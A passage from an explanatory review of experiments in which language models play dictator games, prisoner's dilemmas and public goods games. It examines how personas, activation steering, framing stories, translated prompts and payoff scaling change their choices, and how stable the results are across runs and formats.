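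Researchers can also adjust a trait without describing it in the game prompt. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) used contrasting prompts, much as Zhang and colleagues did with generosity, to find each of the Big Five personality traits in the internal activity of Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. The researchers then strengthened or weakened each trait while the model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. They measured how often it forgave, retaliated, was exploited or defected unprovoked, which distinguishes kinds of cooperation that a single cooperation rate would combine. The method still depends on written descriptions of the traits, because the contrasting prompts define what counts as "agreeable".

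## Personas that have little effect or the opposite effect

Researchers often simulate people by giving a model a life story, with an age, a job and a home town. In the dictator game, this usually changes the model's explanation more than its offer. Prompts that state a motive are unreliable too. In one large 2026 experiment, five models cooperated more often when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative, as long as the game's penalties were small numbers.

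### Sixty invented people in the dictator game

Cook and colleagues gave 60 descriptive personas to the eight smaller models from their dictator game. The personas came from Nemotron-Personas, a collection of fictional profiles that the chipmaker NVIDIA released in 2025. NVIDIA drew the ages, occupations and locations from US population statistics and had language models turn them into prose. One profile describes Kayla, a married 54-year-old secretary with a high-school education. She is warm, organised and good at mentoring younger colleagues, and has an "occasional competitive streak", but the profile includes nothing about how she feels about sharing money.

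The researchers varied how they told the model to adopt the persona and whether the description went in the system message, which holds standing instructions, or in the user's message. For seven of the models, they collected about 25,000 offers each and calculated the percentage of the variation in offers that the choice of persona could explain. This would be 100 percent if each persona always made its own fixed offer, and close to zero if all 60 personas made the same mix of offers.

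The personas and their position in the prompt explained 65 percent of the variation for Gemma 3, but between 1 and 6 percent for the other six of these seven models. These figures measure differences between personas, so they would not capture an effect that all 60 shared. Such an effect is possible, since Gemma 3 gave nothing without a persona but generally gave something with one.

Moving the same description from one part of the prompt to the other should not matter, but it changed Gemma 3's average offer by 18.5 percent of the pot. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) lists persona format as one of several small choices that researchers rarely check together. Cook and colleagues also report that Gemma 3 was more likely to act selfishly when given a persona with a background in business, education or science. But dividing 60 people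 by subject, city, age and attitude to risk leaves very few in each group, so a handful of profiles could produce this pattern.

The other models typically kept their near-even offer and adapted their reasons to the character. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant named Kathleen with a graduate degree, offered 45 percent as "a practical approach that aligns with my professional values". From the explanation alone, a reader would think the persona had shaped the decision, but the model also offered nearly half when it played as Player A without a persona.

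A small effect may be accurate, since real secretaries and accountants may well give similar amounts. Cook and colleagues did not compare the personas with real people of the same backgrounds. But their result shows that adding backgrounds like these will not, in most of these models, produce the wide spread of offers found among people.

In a second task, the models looked for work and chose whether to accept a wage or wait for a better one. The researchers expected the personas to convey different degrees of patience and willingness to take risks. But the personas explained at most 6 percent of the variation in this task, and only about 1 percent for Gemma 3, so a model that responds to personas in one task may not respond to them in another.

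### Changing the model's activity instead of its prompt

Cook and colleagues had more success with control vectors, which alter the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words. One might begin "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "You are a fair and equitable agent", before both presented the currency-trade version of the dictator game. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity for each prompt and subtracted one record from the other. Because the prompts were otherwise identical, the result should mostly reflect the difference between the two motives.

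If h is the model's activity at one stage of its computation and Δ is the difference extracted from the pairs, the altered activity is:

h′ = h + s · Δ

The researchers choose s, which sets the direction and strength of the change. Positive values push the activity towards the "rationally optimizing" prompts, and negative values push it towards the "fair and equitable" ones. The model's parameters and the prompt stay the same.

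The researchers applied these vectors to Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 while the models played the ordinary dictator game. Positive values moved offers towards zero, and negative values towards half. Even Gemma 3 moved towards an equal split, but only at extreme values. The vectors came from the currency trade, so their effect on the ordinary game suggests they captured something more general than the answer to one prompt.

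Internal steering did better than personas here, but the comparison changes two things at once. The personas described a background and went into the prompt, while the control vectors came from sentences that named a motive and acted on the model's internal activity. Cook and colleagues do not report what happened when "You are a fair and equitable agent" appeared in the prompt of the ordinary game. Without that test, we can't tell how much of steering's advantage came from the method and how much from stating a motive. In the results from Horton and colleagues, one-sentence motives almost completely determined the choices of four models, which suggests that the motive accounts for a good deal of the advantage.

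Control vectors were also less dependable in the job search, where the researchers built separate vectors for patience and risk tolerance. A risk vector moved Phi 4 across a wide range of patience levels but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength.

### Selfish characters who share

Leon and colleagues' Split or Steal experiment, published in July 2026, included characters with much clearer motives than Kayla's. Pedro sells cars and always thinks of his own financial gain, and Tiago does whatever benefits him most, without remorse. The self-interested characters stole more often than the generous ones, but they still split in most rounds. Across all 20 characters, one player exploited the other in fewer than 11 percent of rounds.

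The models may still have followed the personas. The game awarded the same points as Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, where constant defection against a tit-for-tat partner earns less than half as much as cooperating until the last round. With a partner who retaliates, a shrewd Pedro would therefore play almost exactly like a generous person, and their overall cooperation rates would be nearly the same.

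For Phi 4 and Ministral 3, a strong default towards splitting is the simpler explanation, since they nearly always split, whoever they were playing. The set-up also encouraged splitting, because the players exchanged friendly messages before each choice. Ministral's agents often ended theirs by announcing their decision, which the partner could read before choosing. The partner's prompt gave it no strategy, so its behaviour may have varied with the conversation. A scripted partner that always split would test a selfish persona better, because stealing would then earn more than splitting in every round.

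### One prisoner's dilemma in ten different units

A persona can also push choices in the wrong direction. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, found this while testing whether models respond to the size of the numbers in a game. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, had designed the game and tried it on four older models. It casts the players as suspects under interrogation, who each choose Option A or Option B and receive these penalties (own penalty first):

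| | Other picks A | Other picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick A | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Pick B | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Option A is defection. It reduces a player's penalty from 10 to 6 if the other player picks A, and from 2 to 0 if the other picks B. But if both pick A, they each get a penalty of 6, instead of the 2 they would each get if both picked B.

Multiplying every penalty by ten only changes the unit. Penalties of 2, 6 and 10 become 20, 60 and 100. Defecting now reduces a player's penalty by 40 or 20 instead of 4 or 2, and mutual defection gives each player a penalty of 60, compared with 20 for mutual cooperation. If q is the chance that the other player cooperates, defecting reduces the penalty by 4 − 2q on average in the original game and 40 − 20q in the new one. Both are positive for every q, so defecting always gives the lower expected penalty. The same holds over ten rounds, because every plan's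 total penalty is ten times larger and the same plan still has the lowest total.

The social preferences described earlier lead to the same prediction. In the Fehr–Schmidt function, multiplying both payoffs by ten also multiplies the gap between them by ten, so the utility of every outcome is multiplied by ten and their ranking stays the same.

The prediction can fail if a player cares about something that doesn't grow with the numbers. Suppose she would accept up to 3 extra penalty points to stay loyal to a partner. Staying loyal adds between 2 and 4 points to her penalty in the original game, between 0.2 and 0.4 when the penalties are a tenth as large, and between 20 and 40 when they are ten times as large. She would be loyal in the small version and disloyal in the large one. Han and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since the crime story and the persona stay the same at every scale.

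The researchers multiplied the original penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and used five languages. They gave every agent one of two personas, "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and did not tell it its partner's. Each model played only against itself, in games of ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds. Each model played ten games for every combination of penalty scale, language and the four persona pairings, so five models played 10,000 games in all. The researchers tested a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in the same way but reported its results in an appendix, because Google had labelled it a preview and might not keep that version available.

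The table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The persona effect is the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish one, in percentage points. If the personas work as intended, the effect should be positive.

| Model | Cooperation across scales (%) | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
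| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68 | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87 | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40–49 | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91 | −44 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58–65 | +58 | +68 |

#### What the size of the numbers did

All six models' cooperation rates varied with the scale of the penalties by more than chance would explain. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate varied by only 8 percentage points, while Grok 4.20's varied by 64. Grok cooperated in 27 percent of decisions at the smallest penalties, 91 percent when the penalties were twice the original, and 65 percent when they were a hundred times the original.

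A player who places a fixed value on loyalty would do the opposite of Grok and cooperate most when the penalties are smallest. Human experiments don't offer a precedent for Grok's behavior either. They mostly find that stakes have modest effects, which appear when the money becomes large relative to income, but much of the change here occurred among numbers below the original ones.

The effect was also present from the first round, when agents had seen only their instructions and the penalties. Grok's cooperation rate in that round varied by 76 points across the scales.

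Averaging over models hides much of this and could suggest that they are fairly steady when none of them is. The five models in the main analysis changed by 25 points on average, but their combined rate changed by only 15, because some became more cooperative at scales where others became less so.

The pattern also varied by language. English prompts produced the largest swings in cooperation in four of the five main models, and Grok's cooperation in English rose from 14 percent to nearly 100. As penalties increased from the smallest to the original level, GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rose from 45 to 86 percent in English but fell from 75 to 55 percent in French. No language produced the most cooperation in every model. At the original penalties, Claude cooperated most in Chinese, GPT in English, Gemini 3.5 in Arabic, and Qwen and Grok in Vietnamese.

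### Why would a selfish persona cooperate more?

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty is above 1, all five models in the main analysis cooperated more with the selfish persona than with the cooperative one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was not in the main analysis, did not. Qwen and Grok showed the reversal at every scale. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated in 7 percent of decisions with the cooperative persona and 80 percent with the selfish one.

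A model's overall cooperation rate can hide such a reversal. At the smallest penalties, Claude cooperated in about 30 percent of decisions with the cooperative persona and 51 percent with the selfish one. At the largest penalties, the two figures were swapped. Its overall rate was 41 percent with the cooperative persona and 40 percent with the selfish one.

A selfish player can benefit from cooperating in a repeated game if this keeps its partner cooperating, but that doesn't explain Qwen's choices. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated, and it mostly repeated its own previous choice. In 60 percent of its games, it picked the same option in all ten rounds. The persona seems to have determined Qwen's choice at the start, but in the wrong direction.

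#### Cooperating with whom?

Han and colleagues think the most likely explanation for Qwen's and Grok's results is that "cooperative" has two meanings in a police interrogation. A suspect can cooperate with her partner by protecting him or with the police by informing on him. A model that took the word in the second sense would choose Option A, which the experiment counts as defection. The researchers did not test this conjecture and make no claim about the cause.

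The ambiguity explains only part of the result. It gives a cooperative agent a reason to betray its partner, but it doesn't explain why a selfish agent would protect its partner, since betrayal always lowers the agent's own penalty in that round. It also can't alone explain why the persona effect changed direction for Claude and Gemini 3.5, because the story was identical at every scale. Claude's effect went from −23 points with penalties of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 to +21 with penalties of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Researchers could test the conjecture by keeping the penalties and replacing the interrogation with a story without police.

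#### Penalties that look like rewards

Another explanation, equally untested, is that Qwen treated the penalties in the table as rewards. On that reading, option B gives a player 10 instead of 6 if the other picks A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other picks B, so a selfish player picks B. Two players who both pick A get 6 each instead of 2, so A is the cooperative option. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the experiment would record selfish choices as cooperation and vice versa, which would explain both halves of Qwen's behaviour.

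Two of the five prompts, the Arabic and Chinese versions, list the outcomes as penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. Buscemi and colleagues had translated the prompts by machine and asked native speakers to edit them. Han and colleagues noticed the error but kept it so that their prompts would match the published ones. They therefore treat the five languages as five different prompts and do not attribute differences between them to language or culture.

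The error also matters for the persona results. At ten times the original penalties, Grok cooperated in nearly every decision in English, French and Vietnamese, regardless of persona. Averaged across all five languages, the selfish persona still raised cooperation by 21 points. That entire increase must have come from the Chinese and Arabic prompts, where it averaged about 50 points, so at this scale Grok's reversal appears only in the two languages with the contradictory instruction.

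The faulty prompts in Chinese and Arabic can't explain all of the reversals. Even a complete reversal in those two languages would lower the average effect across all five by only 40 points. Averaged over the two smallest scales, the reversals in Gemini 3.5, Grok and Qwen are all larger than that, and Qwen's is so large that it must have occurred in every language, including English. The reversals in Claude and GPT are small enough to have come entirely from Chinese and Arabic, but it is unclear whether they did, because the study's tables do not separate the persona effect by language.

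#### The other candidates

Han and colleagues discuss four possible causes of the sensitivity to scale, but their design can't separate them. The story and persona stay fixed while the numbers change, so a model may give the text more or less weight relative to the penalties. That could strengthen or weaken a persona's effect, but it doesn't obviously explain why the effect would reverse.

Another possibility is that models handle numbers below 1 differently, because such numbers are rare in text about rewards and break into different tokens. Simple formatting is unlikely to be the reason. Adding a third decimal place changed Gemini 3.5's cooperation by about 1 point, while raising the penalties from a tenth of their original size to full size changed it by nearly 10. Decimals alone can't explain the switch in Claude and Gemini either, because the prompts on both sides of the switch contained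 decimals.

The remaining possible explanations are differences in post-training and a distorted version of how people write about large and small amounts. Researchers could test the first by comparing one open model before and after post-training. They could test the second by describing the outcomes only as best, second best and so on, which removes the numbers but keeps the dilemma.

### When a persona can be expected to work

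These experiments suggest that a persona is most reliable when it specifies which numbers matter, as in Horton and colleagues' "You only care about your own payoff." With "You are selfish," the model has to work out which option a selfish character would choose. This comparison is tentative because the games also differed. A direct test would use a persona such as "You only care about keeping your own penalty low" in the interrogation game.

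A persona can have less effect when it conflicts with the rest of the prompt. Han and colleagues told every agent, at least in the correctly worded versions, to minimise its own total penalty. This instruction conflicts with a cooperative persona and agrees with a selfish one, much as Phelps and Russell's instruction to earn money conflicted with their altruistic roles. The conflict might help to explain why GPT-5.4 Nano's persona effect was close to zero at larger penalties. It can't explain a reversal, because the selfish persona and the instruction both tell the agent to look after itself.

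The amount of reasoning may also matter. A complete set of 40,000 decisions used about 80,000 output tokens, or two per decision, so the models answered without writing out calculations. Grok ran in its non-reasoning version. Lu and colleagues limited GPT-4o's replies to 20 characters in the other experiment where a selfish persona had the opposite effect. A model that first wrote out what each option would cost might be less likely to confuse penalties with rewards or to pick an option because of one word in the persona. Han and colleagues did not test this, and most of their models were small and cheap. The reversals may therefore not occur in the strongest current models or in models that reason before they answer.

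Results do not carry over even between closely related models. With the same prompts and small penalties, the cooperative persona lowered cooperation by 46 points in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and raised it by 58 in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Researchers therefore need to check each persona on the model, wording and payoffs they plan to use. This can be cheap, since the full set of 2,000 games cost less than $6 for each of the Gemini models and $67 for Grok, the most expensive of the six.

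## Priming and framing through setting, story and language

A persona changes who is playing. An experimenter can also leave the player alone and change the description of the game, or the text that comes before it. Here are three ways to alter the prompt for a prisoner's dilemma without touching its payoffs:

- A frame puts the choice in a setting: "You and your neighbour each decide whether to help clear a shared path or stay at home."
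- A prime leaves the rules in neutral words, but the model first reads something else, such as a fable about brothers who learn to work together.
- A persona also leaves the rules alone and adds a line such as "You care about your neighbours."

A model that cooperates because of the persona is following instructions. The frame gives no such instruction, but it describes a different social situation, and people may have reasons to help a neighbour that they don't have to help a stranger. The fable contains no information about the game or the other player, so a player with fixed preferences should ignore it. Many experiments mix these methods.

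### Renaming the game for people

In 2004, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published experiments in which American students and Israeli pilots played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some players were told it was called the "Community Game" and others the "Wall Street Game". *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which reviews such studies, lists a difference in cooperation of 34.6 percentage points among 48 players. The name affected cooperation from the first round. People who tried to predict the players' choices from their reputations greatly underestimated the name's effect, and the reputations did not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

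Later studies support a smaller and less reliable effect. In a 2012 experiment with 448 people, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a difference of 18.5 points between a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game". Only two of the eleven experiments in the review, this one included, found a clearly significant difference, and three others showed a difference in the opposite direction. No study that compared a suggestive name with a neutral one found a significant effect. The researchers behind the review also ran public goods games with 188 people in Zurich. The name made no clear difference in a single round, but over ten rounds people contributed more to a "Community Game" than to a "Wall Street Game". Averages can also hide differences between people. *Gender differences in social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2013) found that women responded strongly to the frame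 and men did not.

When names do matter, they seem to work mainly by changing what people expect of each other. In the 2012 experiment, the effect disappeared when the players moved one after the other, or when only one of them controlled her own move. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2019) found a similar pattern with a different change of wording. In one version of the dilemma, players chose how much of their own money to give to the other person, and in the other version they chose how much of the other person's money to take, with identical possible payoffs. Cooperation was more than twice as high in the giving version, and players also expected more of it from their partners. The same change made no significant difference to 96 players in the dictator game, who had no need to predict anyone's behaviour.

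A conditional cooperator can therefore respond to a game's name without changing her preferences. Suppose again that a player has α = 1 and β = 0.5 in the dilemma that pays 14 each for mutual cooperation. If she believes the other player will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 14q − 3(1 − q) to her and defecting is worth 12q + 10(1 − q). Cooperating is better when q is above 13/15, or about 87 percent. If the name "Community Game" raises her estimate of q from 80 to 90 percent, she will switch from defecting to cooperating, while a selfish player would defect under either name.

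Sensitivity to wording is thus not a fault peculiar to language models, and in a game with another player it can be quite sensible.

### Chief executives, colleagues and friends

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested how much the setting matters compared with the payoffs. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the results are now history. The settings were a summit between two countries, a meeting of two chief executives, a meeting of two industry leaders about environmental policy, a talk between colleagues competing for promotion, and a decision between friends. The researchers combined each setting with four games, which use the same four numbers in different places (the model's own points are shown):

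| Game | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only the model defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

A player who wants the most points should always defect in the prisoner's dilemma and always cooperate in the prisoner's delight. She should match the other player's choice in the stag hunt and do the opposite in snowdrift. Each model answered 300 times for each of the 20 combinations.

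GPT-3.5 usually defected, and the setting affected its choices more than the game did. It often defected even in the prisoner's delight, and in one explanation it said it preferred 2 points to 3 because 2 was higher. It tended to cooperate most when the setting was an interaction between friends or the summit. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* cites a 1974 study in which people showed a similar tendency, cooperating more in "international negotiations" than in "economic bargaining".

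GPT-4 responded more to the payoffs, but crudely. It mostly cooperated in the two games where mutual cooperation pays 10 and defected in the two where it pays 5, and the payoffs for facing a defector had little effect on its choices. Between friends, however, it cooperated in all four games. Llama 2 also cooperated most between friends, followed by the environmental meeting, and its choices varied more from game to game than GPT-4's.

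The researchers changed the goal along with the setting, so the large effect of the friendship story may not come from framing alone. The chief executive's aim was to earn the largest profit for the firm, while the friend's was to choose what would be best for the friendship and fit her personal values, with points as a "subjective score" of this. Taken literally, the points already include the value of the friendship, which makes defection correct in the prisoner's dilemma. But exploiting a friend hardly seems best for the friendship, so GPT-4 had to follow either the story or the points, and choosing the story was not obviously a mistake. When the researchers asked for its reasons, GPT-4 said it should cooperate partly because the decision would happen only once, leaving no later chance to make amends.

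In early 2025, Buscemi and colleagues tested a more drastic change on newer models. They retold the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane crash survivors on an uninhabited island who must decide whether to hunt together. They report that cooperation stayed as high as before, but give no figures. Elsewhere they describe defection as the more common outcome in the original game. The new story also replaced the penalties with consequences described in words, such as starvation if the survivors failed to cooperate, so the payoffs may have changed. When asked, the models recognised the story as a prisoner's dilemma, so a new setting doesn't necessarily hide a famous game.

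Other models from that period varied in their response to framing. When a public goods game was described as a community project, o1-mini free-rode less, while Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed its behavior. None of these tests included the strongest current models.

### Bedtime stories before a public goods game

In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) gave the players a text to read before the game and kept the rules the same. In each of five rounds, four agents, all copies of Llama 3.1 70B, received 10 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so an agent got back 0.375 tokens for each token it contributed. Each agent would earn 75 tokens over the game if everyone contributed everything, and 50 if nobody contributed.

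There were twelve conditions. Eight used summaries of stories about cooperation, including one about an old man's sons and one about a turnip. In the other four, the agents read one of two nonsense stories, an instruction to maximise their own reward, or nothing. The first two columns below show contributions as a percentage of the maximum, and the last shows the average number of tokens an agent earned:

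| What the agent read | Same text for all four | One player always gives nothing | Tokens earned in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 49 | 74 |
| Instruction to maximise own reward | 48 | 50 | 91 |
| Nonsense stories | 66–72 | 60 | 68–71 |
| Cooperation stories | 71–96 | 55–72 | 64–68 |

When all four agents read the same cooperation story, they contributed 86 percent on average across the eight stories, 31 points more than with no story. But the nonsense stories also raised contributions, by an average of 14 points, so nearly half of the increase may have little to do with the cooperation theme. One cooperation story, based on the *Odyssey*, did no better than the more effective nonsense story.

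The prompt here also went beyond priming. It introduced each story with "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story", which comes close to an instruction to act on the story's moral. Großmann and colleagues note that the cooperation stories also contain many words about teamwork, and they do not interpret the effect as human-like priming. A cleaner test would put the story first without comment, as if it belonged to an unrelated task.

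The effect of the stories also depended on the other players. In another experiment, one of the four players contributed nothing in every round. The other three contributed 61 percent on average with a cooperation story, about the same as with a nonsense story. The agents seem to have behaved as conditional cooperators, and the stories made them more generous only when the other players also contributed.

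They were much less sensitive to the cost of contributing. In groups of 32, each token returned less than 0.05 to its contributor, so the cost of giving a token rose to 0.95, from 0.63 in groups of four. Agents with the turnip story still contributed 98 percent, compared with 95 percent in the smaller groups, and agents with no story stayed at about 54 percent. A player who gave her own payoff much weight would contribute less at the higher cost, but one concerned only with the group's total earnings would not, since each contributed token still adds half a token to that total.

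#### Shared and differing stories

In the last experiment, each agent received one of the twelve texts at random. Agents given the selfish instruction earned the most, and those given cooperation stories earned the least. Großmann and colleagues conclude that the benefit of shared stories reverses when agents receive different ones.

The mixed groups do not show this, because they differ in more than whether the stories match. They include agents told to be selfish and agents given no story, and the measure changes from contributions to earnings. Whoever contributes least always earns most, so we would expect agents that read cooperation stories to have low earnings if the stories were still making them contribute.

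In mixed groups, selfish agents exploited generous ones, as they would in any public goods game. Agents that had read about the old man's sons earned about 74 tokens each when everyone in the group had read that story, but 64 in mixed groups. Agents given the selfish instruction earned about 62 tokens among themselves and 91 in mixed groups. Testing whether differences between the stories matter would require giving each agent a different cooperation story and leaving out the selfish instruction, as Großmann and colleagues suggest for future work.

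### Disguising the dictator game as a trade

The offers in Cook and colleagues' dictator game generally fell when they disguised the game as a currency trade, but their full set of disguises gives a less uniform picture. In one, the user has brought yen home from Japan and can either exchange them at the full rate or sell them to somebody at a discount. In another, a landlord can offer a tenant a lower rent. In each case the discount corresponds to the share that the dictator gives away. These are the study's regression estimates for small sums, in percent, when the prompt did not ask for a rationale:

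| Model | Ordinary game, advising Player A | Discount on yen for an acquaintance | Rent reduction (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 39 | 22, 6 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 53 | 16, 6 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 13 | 26, 28 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 16 | 23, 23 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 13, 12 |

The advising version is the fairest comparison because the user with the yen also asks for advice. The match is imperfect because only Player A has a stated goal. Three of the five models offered less in the yen sale, and Phi 4 still recommended giving away half. Gemma 3 became more generous when the subject was rent.

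In a version with a professional currency trader selling to an institution, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick offered nothing. But both had also offered almost nothing as advisers in the ordinary game, so disguising the game may have made little difference.

Much of the remaining change is reasonable. The pot in the dictator game belongs to nobody until someone divides it, while the yen already belong to the user, and most people would see no unfairness in selling them at the market rate. One of the rent versions involves no decision, because the tenant wants to know how large a reduction the landlord will probably offer. A model can answer that without any preference about how to divide money.

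In half of Cook and colleagues' yen prompts, the buyer was the user's best friend, and in the other half an acquaintance. Human dictators give less as social distance grows, so a player with social preferences should give a best friend a larger discount. None of the five models gave a clearly larger one, and the estimated differences were no more than about 2 points. Asking OLMo 2 for a rationale, however, lowered its discount by 21 points. At least in these prompts, the models responded to the subject of the story and the form of the answer but not to the relationship between the buyer and the user.

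### Five languages or five prompts

Translating a prompt is meant to change its wording but not its meaning. In their original study, Buscemi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and a GPT-4 model play in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. They measured total penalties, which are lower when the players cooperate more.

Penalties were generally lower in English, especially for Claude and the GPT model. They were high in Chinese and Vietnamese, especially for Mistral Large, and more variable in French and Arabic. Mistral Large was the least consistent across languages, while Llama's choices changed little.

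The researchers suggest that the models cooperate more in English because it is their main training language, and that linguistic or cultural differences make the game harder to interpret in French or Arabic. Results from a second game, the "battle of the sexes", complicate this explanation, because all four models cooperated most in French. In this game, the players earn 10 and 7 if they choose the same option and nothing if they don't, but they disagree about which option is better.

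The prompts are also a poor basis for conclusions about culture. The Arabic and Chinese versions contain the contradictory instruction about rewards that Han and colleagues later noticed. Each language had only one translation, so any effect of the language can't be separated from the effect of the translator's choices. In the later payoff-scaling experiment, the language that produced the most cooperation differed between models.

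### Telling a changed situation from an artefact

New wording can reasonably change a choice if it alters what the player expects of her partner, how much she cares about him, who owns the money or what she is trying to achieve. If it alters none of these, any change in her choice is an artefact of the wording. Moral language falls between these two cases. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports an effect on people, but a label such as "betrayal" also indicates how others will judge the player's choice.

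Building on the human experiments, a researcher could test a model with ten versions of a prisoner's dilemma set in a community and ten set on a stock market, keeping the payoffs, goal, role and answer format the same in all twenty. The model would get each version in two forms, one in which both players choose at the same time and one in which it chooses after learning that its partner has cooperated. The researcher would also ask the model to predict its partner's choice in the first form, but in separate queries, because asking for a prediction can change the model's own choice, as it did with GPT-4 in the repeated game.

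If the community setting works through expectations, as it seems to in people, the model should predict more cooperation and cooperate more when the players choose at the same time. The setting should stop making a difference once the model knows that its partner has cooperated. To test this, the researcher should tell the model its partner's actual first move instead of asking for a plan that covers every possible move. People who make such plans tend to cooperate less than their expectations would suggest, apparently because planning draws their attention to a different norm.

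If the setting still affects the model's choice when the partner's move is known, expectations about that move can't be the reason. The model may give more weight to a neighbour's payoff than to a trader's. If so, it should also cooperate more with a close friend than with an acquaintance, and less as helping becomes more expensive. If neither happens, the model is probably responding to words associated with cooperation.

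Comparing the ten versions of each setting shows how much the exact wording matters. Suppose cooperation averages 70 percent in the community versions and 50 percent in the stock-market versions. If each version stays within five points of its group's average, the setting is a good explanation for the difference. If the versions range from 20 to 90 percent in both groups, an experimenter who had written only one of each could have found almost any result, including more cooperation in the stock-market version.

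The same method works for stories and languages. Experiments should compare a story about cooperation with several nonsense stories of similar length, because reading any story may change the model's choices. They should test each language with several independent translations, and a second translator should turn each one back into English before the experiment begins. That check could have caught the instruction to maximise penalties.

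## Stability across runs, formats and models

Suppose an experiment finds that a model cooperates in 98 percent of its decisions. Anyone who repeats it may get a different figure, because the model draws its answers at random, the new prompt words the same game differently, the developer has updated the model, or the second experimenter uses another model. Each possibility needs its own test:

| Stability over | What the researcher does | What this can reveal |
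|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Sends one prompt to one model many times | The choice is close to a coin toss |
| Equivalent wordings | Sends one model several prompts with the same content | The choice depends on layout or phrasing |
| Versions of a model | Repeats the same prompts after an update | The developer has changed the behaviour |
| Different models | Sends the same prompts to several models | The result holds for one product only |

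*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses two terms from psychological testing: "test-retest reliability" for consistency across repeated runs, and "parallel-forms reliability" for consistency across equivalent wordings.

A study that sends one prompt to ten models can rank them, but it can't show whether rewording the prompt would change the ranking. If a researcher repeats a single query six months later and gets a different answer, the cause could be chance or a model update. She has to run the prompt many times on both dates to tell which. Many studies omit some of these tests. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares open models with human players and leaves independent repeat runs and alternative prompts to future work.

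### Repeated runs of one prompt

Some models give almost the same answer in every run, while others vary more. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, as the responder in an ultimatum game, accepted as little as $1 in all 100 runs. Across the study's games, Llama and Qwen made more scattered choices.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) measured how consistent simulated survey answers were across repeated runs. Three models each played 340 people and answered two questions ten times per person. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between the simulated people rather than between runs, was about 0.97 or higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4-mini it was 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other, so up to two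 fifths of the variation came from differences between runs.

Retesting is necessary even at a temperature of zero. Small rounding differences in the computation can change an answer, and so can an unannounced update from the developer. Some providers also reuse stored replies, which could make a model look more stable than it is.

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, asked eight models, at a temperature of zero, to choose between two values, such as security and power, in a professional dilemma. When Lee repeated some of the prompts three to four weeks later, the models made the same choice 91.7 to 98.6 percent of the time. Each model also wrote five stories around the same conflict of values, and all five led to the same choice in only 57.4 to 69.2 percent of cases.

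These two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because five answers have more chances to disagree than two. Suppose each story leads to the model's usual choice with probability p. All five then agree with probability p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵, and any two agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all five agree 57.4 percent of the time, p is about 0.895, and two stories would agree about 81 percent of the time. If all five agree 69.2 percent of the time, two would agree about 87 percent of the time. A new story still changed more choices than a month's wait did, but the gap is much smaller than it first appears. The models also wrote the stories, so some of the five may have described different dilemmas.

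### One persona in three formats

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect of layout on cooperation. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got nothing. Both copies had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for patterns it can exploit and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as a short paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times at a temperature of 0.3.

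GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 percent of decisions when the persona was written as a paragraph and in 23.0 percent when it was written as a list. The table below gives the changes in cooperation in percentage points, including those from two further experiments in which the persona stayed a paragraph. An asterisk marks a change that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

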